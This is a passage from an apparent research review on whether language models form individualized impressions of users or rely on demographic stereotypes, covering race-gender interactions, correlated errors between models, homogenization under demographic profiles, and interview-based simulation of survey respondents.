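so the interaction is about 0.46 points. Like the Harvard degree in the made-up example, race changes direction, lowering men's scores and raising women's. The effects are small, but they rule out a fixed amount per attribute.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, studied models that represent documents as lists of numbers. An employer could use such models to find the résumés closest to a job description. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reports that these models preferred Black women's names 67% of the time and Black men's 15%, and that looking at race or gender alone would have missed the harm to Black men.

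The pattern isn't universal. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers from four racial groups and two genders and rate their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. Some advertisements used coded language that discourages certain applicants. For these, Black women averaged 6.80 and Black men 6.78. No racial group had a gender gap above 0.16 points, so the gaps in any two groups differed by at most 0.32. Tests found no evidence of an interaction between race and gender for either type of advertisement ($p = 0.62$ and $0.21$), though pooling the six models could have hidden interactions that ran in opposite directions in different models. The task also differed from An and colleagues', whose models judged applicants rather than playing them.

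*Fairness Is Not Enough* found no consistent direction either. Its results varied with the chatbot, the résumé and the combination of race and gender. The largest effect was a penalty for White men applying for a human resources job, with a standardized size of $d = 6.9$. Here $d$ is the difference in average ratings divided by the spread of ratings within each condition, and some chatbots give nearly the same rating every time. If the spread were half a point, $d = 6.9$ would mean a difference of about 3.5 points on the 100-point scale. Standardized effects are therefore a poor basis for testing additivity, since they can fail to add up merely because the spread differs between conditions.

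Even the clearest of these interactions is compatible with stereotype lookup. Black women are a large group that people often generalize about in text, so a model could have learned a separate stereotype for them. Developers' attempts to correct bias could also have affected some combinations of attributes more than others. Either way, every Black woman with the same résumé would get the same adjustment.

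### Unusual users

There is less evidence about users themselves. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users. A third of the users fitted the stereotype of their occupation or group, a third defied it (such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds), and a third were neutral. The models were then asked for things like a birthday gift idea or a description of the user's home, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked every claim about the user in their responses.

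| Users | Claims based on a stereotype | Claims with no basis | All unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Atypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about atypical users than about typical ones. The models may have detected that the teacher was unusual and responded more cautiously. Or his job and hobbies may have suggested opposite stereotypes, which cancelled out as they would in a sum. The study can't separate these explanations because the three sets of users differed in many other ways. A matched version would test a teacher and a builder with the same hobbies, and also test each with hobbies more typical of their job.

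The scoring also makes emergent attributes hard to recognize. Sun and colleagues accepted claims that restated a fact or went one common-sense step beyond it. Inferring a disillusioned Harvard graduate who turned to carpentry takes more than one step, so the judge might have classed that inference as invented.

Language models invent so many details that a trait typical of neither group is weak evidence of reasoning. A trait should count as emergent only if it appears repeatedly for the combination and rarely for either attribute alone, and if the model's explanation for it depends on both attributes.

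### Interaction inside the user model

None of the studies of users' internal representations described so far tests for an interaction between attributes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could have tested for one, because their messages covered every combination of gender, race and class in equal numbers. But they used a separate probe for each attribute and don't report whether the activations for a combination differ from the sum of its parts.

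Yan and colleagues' reconstructions from single-cue conversations came closer. Their imperfect fit could reflect an interaction, but it could also result from the wording of the cues.

A direct test would apply the earlier formula to activations:

$$\delta = h_{11} - h_{10} - h_{01} + h_{00}.$$

If $\delta$ is zero at some layer, any linear probe's score there, before conversion to a probability, is purely additive. The model's answer could still show an interaction, because later layers can combine the attributes. If $\delta$ isn't zero, the researchers would subtract it from the activations for the combination and check whether the model stops inferring the emergent trait.

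They would also need a control, because almost any two phrases interact to some extent in a nonlinear network. They could, for example, attribute the same two facts to the user's neighbour. If $\delta$ is then equally large and has the same effect on what the model infers about the user, it probably reflects the words in the conversation rather than the model's estimate of the user.

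## What agreement between different models shows

Several models may form the same impression of a user either because they all estimate the person correctly or because they learned the same generalizations from similar text. People also agree strongly in their first impressions of voices and faces, but *Perception of threat and intent to harm from vocal and facial cues* warns against mistaking this agreement for accuracy. *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (Cao and Kosinski, 2024) found that GPT-4's ratings of 226 public figures correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 with the average ratings of human judges. This shows that GPT-4 had learned what people think of these figures, which may differ from what the figures are like.

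Agreement between models is more informative when they are wrong about the person than when they are right. Most questions have several wrong answers, so two models should often give different ones if their errors are independent, but the same one if they apply the same stereotype.

### A worked example

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions about what users believe. Every question has four options, and each model is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 360 questions and both wrong on 160. They will choose the same wrong option on a third of those 160, or about 53. With accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and $k$ options, the expected rate of agreement is

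$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1} = 0.36 + \frac{0.16}{3} \approx 0.41.$$

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this chance agreement with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option.) The correction matters because accurate models agree often in any case. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of questions.

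However, two pairs of models can have the same chance-corrected agreement and still differ in the way that matters here. Each model in this table is 60% accurate, and each pair agrees on 600 questions, so $\kappa$ is 0.32 for both pairs.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | 420 |
| Only one right | 200 | 360 |
| Both wrong, same option | 100 | 180 |
| Both wrong, different options | 200 | 40 |
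| Same option when both are wrong | 33% | 82% |

When both models in Pair A are wrong, they choose the same option no more often than they would by chance. The models in Pair B mostly make the same errors, as they would if they shared a stereotype.

Shared errors can have other causes too. A user's sarcastic remark might mislead any reader, and some wrong options are more plausible than others. A sensible estimator that knows only the user's group would also choose that group's most common answer, so two such estimators would make identical errors. To identify a stereotype, researchers need to know which wrong option the models chose and how much information the models had about the user.

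### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions. In the Hugging Face collection, which covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. In Stanford's Helm collection, which covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

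Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. This may be because capable models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But models are not interchangeable. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), where small models made rough numerical estimates, errors correlated at 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. Similar training text could explain the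 errors that different models share, but so could peculiarities of the questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, though the researchers checked it and concluded that they were not the main cause.

When models share errors, polling more of them doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions on Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. If models share a stereotype about a user, a vote among them would probably preserve it.

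None of these tasks involves judging a person. Kim and colleagues came closer with a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65.

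That figure overstates how much the models have in common, because the researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings. Let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $h$ be the amounts by which the two models and the human rater misjudge an applicant. If these are independent and equally variable,

$$\text{corr}(m_1 - h,\; m_2 - h) = \frac{\text{var}(h)}{\text{var}(m) + \text{var}(h)} = 0.5,$$

although the models share no errors at all. The same problem arises whenever researchers compare models with an unreliable human answer, including a user's answers about themselves.

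Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A language model used to check claims about a user might likewise accept a stereotyped claim because it would have made the same one.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

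*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on requests that have no single right answer, and reports detailed results for 25. Each of the 25 answered each of 100 requests 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers to measure how similar they were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, while randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

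Randomly paired answers usually respond to different requests, so a large gap is unsurprising. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a more demanding comparison between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as that of the least similar pairs of models in the original study.

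This explains much of the effect, but not all. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests of repeated answers from the same model, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas. Neither team had a human baseline. About 80% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared time to a river, but people have used that image since antiquity and might choose it just as often.

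The requests also contained no information about a particular user, so these studies show what models write without it. Different models could share a default response under every position on whether and how models represent users.

Limited evidence suggests that shared text explains some of the convergence. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal representations of four models. Concepts related by topic formed clear clusters in three of them, while synonyms disguised by different wording did so in only one. This suggests that the models learned more reliably which words occur together than which words mean the same thing, though the paper leaves the question open.

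### Two models and the same real people

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) came closest to testing whether different models make the same errors about individuals. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts from 1,214 Italian users, who had also completed a personality questionnaire about themselves. Each model rated every user on five traits, and the researchers averaged each model's repeated ratings. The correlations below control for sex and age.

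| Trait | Two models with each other | Models' average with self-report | Agreement expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Openness | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The last column is the square of the one before it, because two models that each correlate at $r$ with the self-reports and have nothing else in common would correlate with each other at $r^2$. The actual correlations are far higher, so the self-reports don't account for most of the models' agreement. Both models also rated users as less agreeable and less conscientious than the users rated themselves.

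A simple age or gender stereotype can't explain this agreement, because the researchers controlled for both. The models may share generalizations about what certain posts reveal, for example that people who post about parties are extraverted. They may also have picked up something real that the questionnaire missed. It had only two questions per trait, and its reliability ranged from 0.32 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The usual correction divides each correlation with self-report by the square root of the reliability, which raises these correlations to between 0.25 and 0.48. Even then, if the models agreed only because they were accurate, they would correlate with each other at 0.23 at most.

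Self-reports are also an imperfect guide to what someone is like. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Facebook friends' ratings of 68 users correlated with the users' self-reports at only 0.30 on average. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the friends' ratings at 0.28. A model whose ratings correlate with self-reports at about 0.3 may therefore be about as accurate as a friend, but the imperfection of self-reports doesn't explain why two models agree so much more with each other.

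The evidence from interviews is also mixed. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models predict how 518 people would rate themselves on ten statements. The highest correlation with the actual ratings was 0.27. All three models' predictions correlated negatively with people's ratings for "is outgoing, sociable" and "has few artistic interests", so the models failed on the same two statements. The researchers don't report whether the models were wrong about the same people.

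### What disagreement shows

The same cue can affect models very differently, which suggests that they have not all learned one fixed stereotype. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotypically Asian topics had a much larger effect on Gemma's user model than on Llama's. Accuracy in predicting real people's judgments also varies by model. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), models from different vendors used the same general method to predict how effective individuals would find certain messages, and their accuracy differed by up to 10 percentage points.

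Models could still share a stereotype but apply it with different strength. If three cues shift one model's estimate by 5, 10 and 20 points and another's by 1, 2 and 4, the shifts are perfectly correlated even though the first model's are five times as large. A difference in which groups are affected is better evidence against a shared stereotype. Gemma's errors, for example, are about race and Llama's are about gender, although the separately trained probes might account for some of that difference.

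Disagreement between models isn't evidence for individualized modeling either, because each model could have its own stereotypes. Two models with conflicting estimates of the same person can't both be right. If both track the individual, their estimates should converge on the person's own answers as the conversation continues.

### A direct test

A direct test would compare several model families' errors about the same real users, with the users' own answers as the standard.

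1. Users talk to a chatbot, then answer multiple-choice questions about their own beliefs, preferences and knowledge. They answer again later so that researchers can estimate how reliable these answers are.
2. Models from different developers receive the same conversations and estimate the probability that the user chose each option. To avoid favouring one model, several models take turns as the original chatbot.
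3. The researchers use other participants' answers to find what is typical of each group, then select users whose own answers are atypical. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) already uses other respondents' answers as a baseline for predicting individuals.
4. When two models are both wrong, the researchers record whether they chose the same option and whether it was the one typical of the user's group.
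5. They repeat the test with one message, several messages and the whole conversation.

The order of the answer options should vary. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that a preference for certain answer letters can make errors look related, though the effect in its data depended on one small model.

The test also needs a stricter comparison than random guessing. Researchers could pair one model's answer about a user with another model's answer about a different user from the same group who gave the same answer to the question. If errors coincide as often in these mismatched pairs as when both models answer about the same user, the overlap depends on the group or the question. If they coincide more often for the same user, both models are using some of the same information about that user, even if they misinterpret it.

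| Position | Shared errors after one message | Shared errors after a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype lookup | Mostly the group's typical answer | Still mostly the group's typical answer |
| Individualized modeling | No particular pull toward the typical answer | Rare, and mostly due to misleading remarks |
| Combined estimate | Mostly the group's typical answer | Much less common, with a weaker pull toward the typical answer |

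Suitable conversations already exist for part of this test. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B inferred the age, gender and country of real chatbot users after researchers removed everything the users had explicitly disclosed. On average, it needed 37% of the conversation history to identify women and 21% to identify men, and its explanations often associated technology with men. Running other model families on the same conversations would show whether they misclassify the same women. Researchers would have to ask them to find out whether the models also misjudge those women's beliefs.

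## What models do with a demographic profile

Many developers personalize a chatbot by giving it a short profile of the user, with attributes such as age, education and occupation. Researchers who simulate survey respondents use similar profiles and call this *demographic prompting*. The profile contains only the groups a person belongs to, so it isolates one part of the combined estimate, the guess about a person based on group membership.

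Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested seven models with such profiles. (This is a different team from the one that told Claude about famous AI researchers, though both have a lead author named Zhong.) They drew 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, which covers social and political attitudes around the world, and picked 55 questions on 11 topics. The models answered these questions under three conditions:

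- *No information.* The model answers from its "general perspective".
- *Profile.* The model sees the user's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. Its instructions are to tailor the answer to the user.
- *Dialogue.* The model sees a conversation of up to five turns in which the user asks for career or investment advice. The user then asks the model to answer the survey question as if it were them.

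The researchers measured alignment by correlating a model's 55 answers for each person with that person's own answers, then averaging the correlations. Profiles raised alignment for five of the seven models. The gains ranged from 0.029 for GPT-5.1 to 0.269 for Llama 3.1 70B, which had the lowest alignment without a profile.

A model can score well on this measure without knowing anything about the person. Some answers are popular with nearly everyone, so a model that gives the popular answer to each question will correlate with almost any respondent. With no information about the user, the models scored between 0.34 and 0.60. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removes each question's average answer before comparing models with people. A demographic profile recovers only about 2% of the remaining variation.

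### The homogenization rate

Zhong and colleagues' main measure of stereotyping is the *homogenization rate*. It compares two distances for each person, one from the person's own answers to the centre of their group and one from the model's answers to the same centre. The centre is the group's median answer to each question. If $x_u$ is the list of person $u$'s own answers, $a_u$ the model's answers for them and $c_g$ the centre of their group, the rate for $N$ people is

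$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\lVert a_u - c_g\rVert < \lVert x_u - c_g\rVert\,\big],$$

the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the centre than their own. Suppose the group's median on a ten-point question is 5 and the user's own answer is 8. A model answer of 6 would count toward the rate. An answer of 9 wouldn't, and neither would an answer of 1, although it is much further from what the user thinks.

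If another randomly chosen member of the group gave the answers, the rate would be about 50%, because either person is equally likely to be closer to the centre. The researchers use this rate as their human baseline.

| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
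| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

When GPT-5.1 was given a demographic profile, its answers were nearer to the group centre than the user's own answers for 80.8% of users, averaged over the six attributes. In both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model had the higher rate.

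A model could get a high rate by giving everyone bland answers that lie near the centre of every group. To rule this out, the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, recalculated the rate after each shuffle, and checked whether the real rate was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. Five models passed for all six attributes, which means their answers were closer to the user's own groups than to arbitrary ones. Qwen2.5 7B passed for three attributes, and Llama 3.1 8B passed for one.

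A sound predictor that has only a demographic profile should stay near the group average, so these models' closeness to it does not establish Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the models replace the individual with a group prototype. A predictor that gave everyone the group's median answer would score close to 100%, though the best guess from six attributes together will differ a little from the centre of any single group. The 50% baseline describes a random member of the group, whose answers would be a poor guess about anyone else's. The permutation test doesn't support the conclusion either, because any model that uses the profile sensibly should pass it.

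The rate is also hard to interpret when a model has personal information. In a small follow-up, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the profile plus statements based on the user's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. The rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements acted as further demographic cues. But true statements about the user's values could also have prevented errors, which would bring the answers closer to both the group centre and the user.

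### When a conversation replaces the profile

Dialogue lowered the homogenization rate in all seven models, from an average of 66.2% to 43.8%. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a profile being a compact label that triggers the group prototype, while a conversation presents the same facts alongside evidence about the individual.

However, GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation from a survey respondent's demographic profile, so anything else the user revealed was invented. A model that used the invented details would move away from the group centre without getting closer to the real person. The alignment scores fit this explanation. In five of the seven models, alignment was lower with dialogue than with a profile. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which had the largest drops in homogenization, had lower alignment with dialogue than with no information.

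A rate well below 50% is itself a warning sign, because a good estimate of a person usually lies closer to the group average than the person does. In the weighting formula for the combined estimate, people vary around their group's average with variance $t^2$, while good estimates of them vary with variance $wt^2$, and $w$ is below 1 until the model has complete information about the person. GPT-5.1's rate of 32.4% therefore looks more like error than individualized modeling. But on another measure in the same paper, all seven models' answers were on average closer to the group centre than people's own, even with dialogue. Both results can be true only if answers for a minority of users moved toward the centre by much more than answers for the rest moved away.

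The spread of answers within groups is better evidence of whether dialogue made the models treat users as individuals. If it did, answers for members of the same group should have become more varied. That happened only for GPT-5.1, whose within-group spread rose from 55% to 69% of the human spread. In the other six models, answers within a group became more alike.

The researchers also tested three models on shortened versions of the career conversations. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 62% after one turn to 57% after three and 37% after five. GPT-5.1's rate stayed above 80% through three turns, then fell to 24% after five. One wouldn't expect such a sudden drop if evidence accumulated gradually. Qwen2.5 72B's rate was still 73% after five turns. The amount of demographic information doesn't explain these drops, because most of it came in the user's first message.

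Zhong and colleagues tested the result on real users with 80 conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between people and chatbots. They measured how far four models' answers were from the centres of the users' demographic groups. For three of the models, the distance was 11 to 16% greater when the model was given the conversation than when it was given a profile. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was 2% and could have been due to chance.

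This check avoids the problem of invented users, because these people revealed real information about themselves. But it measures only how far answers are from the group centre, and an answer can be far from it either because it reflects the user's actual views or because it is wrong. The check shows that models respond differently to a conversation than to a profile, but not whether they understand the user any better.

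### Flattening and exaggeration

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's July 2026 benchmark of synthetic users measures stereotyping by the share of variation that a group explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among people, but 60 to 69% in the models. They explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among people, but up to 67% in the models.

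These are extreme cases. On the American questions, the median excess over the human figure was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Part of that may come from the sample sizes, because the researchers used about 100 respondents per question for the models and the full surveys for people. When $k$ groups have no real effect, they still appear to explain about

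$$\frac{k-1}{n-1}$$

of the variation among $n$ respondents. With seven political groups and 100 respondents, that is 6%. Sample size can't explain a figure above 60%, but it makes the typical excess uncertain.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng present their finding as the opposite of an earlier worry that language models flatten groups. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people of 16 demographic identities. The models' answers were less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted free-text answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of them. For example, the models often described being non-binary as a struggle to get others to use the right pronouns, while non-binary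 people described a range of pronouns and experiences. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, turned GPT-4's answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues found too little variation *within* groups, while Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the share of variation that lies *between* groups. Reducing the variation within groups raises that share, as this made-up example shows.

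| | Variation between groups | Variation within groups | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Model that only flattens | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Model that also exaggerates | 40 | 20 | 67% |

The model in the second row has the correct gap between the groups, while the model in the third has a gap twice as large (variance is in squared units). Both have the same share, so you can't tell from a figure of 60 to 69% whether a model exaggerates the differences between groups.

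In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest demographic group was 2.3 times the human gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the values questions. On one values question, about whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education levels was under 5 percentage points among people and 74 in the model. Small samples also inflate these gaps, but probably not by that much. Bang and colleagues provide better evidence that models exaggerate group differences. Their simulated Americans disagreed too much across parties and too little within each party. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review, likewise notes that models tend to produce less varied answers than people but larger experimental effects.

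Some models also flatten the differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that models often give very similar answers for groups whose real members answer substantially differently. This conflicts with the claim that models exaggerate group differences, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. The result comes from pairs of groups selected for their large differences among people, and a model that gets the sizes of gaps wrong at random will tend to underestimate the largest ones. Whether a model flattens or exaggerates differences between groups also depends on the model and the question.

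Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety within groups to training that rewards the likeliest text, but this is doubtful because average surprisal is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, including those of rare answers. Later stages of training may be a better explanation. The researchers argue more convincingly that writers rarely state their own demographic group, so an outsider may well have written a text that mentions one. In their tests, several models' answers for some groups were closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 kept returning to what such a person can't see. A model can therefore get a group's average answer wrong as well as show too little variation around it.

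### Findings that a sound predictor can't explain

A sound predictor gives each person the expected answer for their profile. If $\hat{y}$ is its answer and $y$ the person's own, then

$$E[\hat{y} \mid g] = E[y \mid g] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) \le \mathrm{Var}(y).$$

If a model answers each profile with the true average for people who fit it, its average answer for any group $g$ in the profile matches the group's real average, so the gaps between groups are the right size. Its answers also can't vary more than people's do. Homogenization and a high share of variation between groups are consistent with both conditions, but some other results are not.

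Zhong and colleagues compared the distances between group centres in the models' answers with those in people's answers. When given a profile, five of the seven models produced distances that were too large. QwQ 32B's were 77% too large, and Llama 3.1 70B's only 3%. GPT-5.1's were 5% too small. GPT-5.1 combined one of the highest homogenization rates with distances that were about right, as one would expect from a fairly sound predictor. The five models that exaggerated the distances may have done so partly because they had to pick a single answer.

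The researchers put more weight on Qwen2.5 7B. A profile lowered its alignment from 0.60 to 0.55, but its homogenization rate was still 69.4%, compared with about 50% for models with no information. They argue that this rules out accuracy as the reason models move toward the group. The result does show that Qwen used the profile badly, because extra information shouldn't make a sound predictor worse. It is weaker evidence of stereotyping, since Qwen passed the permutation test for only three attributes. Alignment and homogenization also measure different things, so a model that gives more middling answers can get closer to the group centre while getting worse at predicting which questions the user would rate high or low.

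Suchecki and Florès (2026) provide the most direct test in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built profiles of 14,000 real people from 28 European countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions for each. Each profile combined ten background facts with the person's own ratings of 21 values, such as caring for nature. They also used regression to estimate the expected human answer for each profile, always leaving out the person in question. This regression is the sound predictor in the table, which sets the total variation in people's answers to 1.

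| | People | Sound predictor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the profile | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Other variation | 0.81 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Squared distance from the expected answer | 0.81 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Correlation with the person's own answer | n/a | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

(The distances leave out each model's tendency to answer too high or too low overall.)

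As Zhong and colleagues' results would suggest, the models' answers were closer to the expected answer than people's were, but they were still far from it. The profile also produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. As a result, the models predicted individuals considerably worse than a simple regression with the same information.

When asked whether obedience is among the most important things for children to learn, both models showed profile-driven variation about 1.2 times the *total* variation in people's answers, which is impossible for a sound predictor. A more flexible regression might find that profiles explain somewhat more than 19% of the variation in people's answers, but that couldn't account for this result. On interest in politics, the models' answers varied too little with the profile. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of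 people, when only 33% had said so themselves, and the profile made much less difference to its answers than to people's.

The models also gave the wrong weight to different parts of the profile. In answers about personal responsibility to reduce climate change, the rating for caring about nature accounted for 62% of what the profile explained for GPT-5-mini, compared with 25% for people. For people, the country they lived in mattered more. In answers about reducing income differences, the rating for equal treatment likewise accounted for 67% for GPT-5-mini and 14% for people. Suchecki and Florès conclude that models rely too heavily on the attribute closest in meaning to the question.

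*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that simulated American partisans with full personas had a larger gap between their feelings toward the two parties than real voters did. Removing only the persona element about hostility between the parties brought the gap down to the survey value.

The models' errors aren't confined to demographic groups. GPT-5-mini treated caring about nature, a personal value, much as it might treat membership in a group, as if people who care about nature also share a view on climate change.

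## Whether interviews and past answers recover the individual

Researchers have tested whether models predict a real person's answers to new questions better from a long interview with that person, or from hundreds of their past survey answers, than from a demographic profile alone.

### Two hours of interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested *interview-grounded simulation*, in which a model reads an interview with a real person and then answers questions as that person. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, a sociological study, that covered people's life stories, politics, health and household budgets, and it added its own follow-up questions. Each participant's answers totaled about 6,500 words on average.

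Participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and attitudes. They also took a Big Five personality test and played five economic games for real money. They repeated all of this two weeks later so the researchers could measure test-retest agreement, or how often people repeat their own answers.

In the November 2026 revision of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each participant's first set of answers from five kinds of information. The researchers had dropped 27 of the 177 GSS questions because the interview asked almost the same thing. When they gave the model a participant's survey answers, they withheld the answers it had to predict and, for the personality test, every answer about the trait being predicted.

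| Source of the prediction | GSS answers predicted exactly | Average error, personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error, games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer or average | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Model with five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Model with a short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
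| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Model with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On the GSS, predictions from demographic facts were hardly more accurate than predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone. Predictions from the interview closed half the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers, and predictions from the interview and survey answers together closed two thirds of it.

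The model with demographic facts was wrong on 39.6% of answers. With the interview and survey answers, its accuracy was 12.4 percentage points higher, so this personal evidence must have corrected at least $12.4/39.6$, or 31%, of those errors. A model that gave the same group-typical answer whatever else it knew could not have corrected any of them.

Some of the improvement may still come from better information about groups. The five demographic facts were age, gender, race, political ideology and party. The interview also revealed education, religion, occupation, income and many other facts that place a person in a narrower group. None of the study's five conditions gave the model all these facts without the rest of the interview, so the results don't show how much of the nine-point gain a fuller demographic profile alone would have produced.

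Part of the gain from survey answers may also reflect how people happened to answer on one occasion. When the researchers scored the same predictions against participants' second set of answers, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the interview and survey answers combined, by 1.6 for survey answers alone and by 0.9 for the interview alone, but hardly changed for demographic facts. The interview and survey answers combined were still the most accurate, at 70.7%.

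### Where the 85% comes from

The 2024 version is widely quoted as showing that simulated people are 85% accurate. That figure is a ratio. For each participant, Park and colleagues calculated

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of answers the model predicted}}{\text{share of answers the participant repeated}}$$

and then averaged the results. The model, GPT-4o, predicted 68.85% of answers, and participants repeated 81.25% of their own, which gives about 0.85.

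The 85% isn't comparable with the revision's 69.4%, which is the unnormalized share of answers predicted correctly. The 2024 version also used an older model and scored all 177 questions, including those the interview had practically asked. Without those questions, 150 remain, on which normalized accuracy with interviews was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Opus 5.5, so the results improved slightly between versions.

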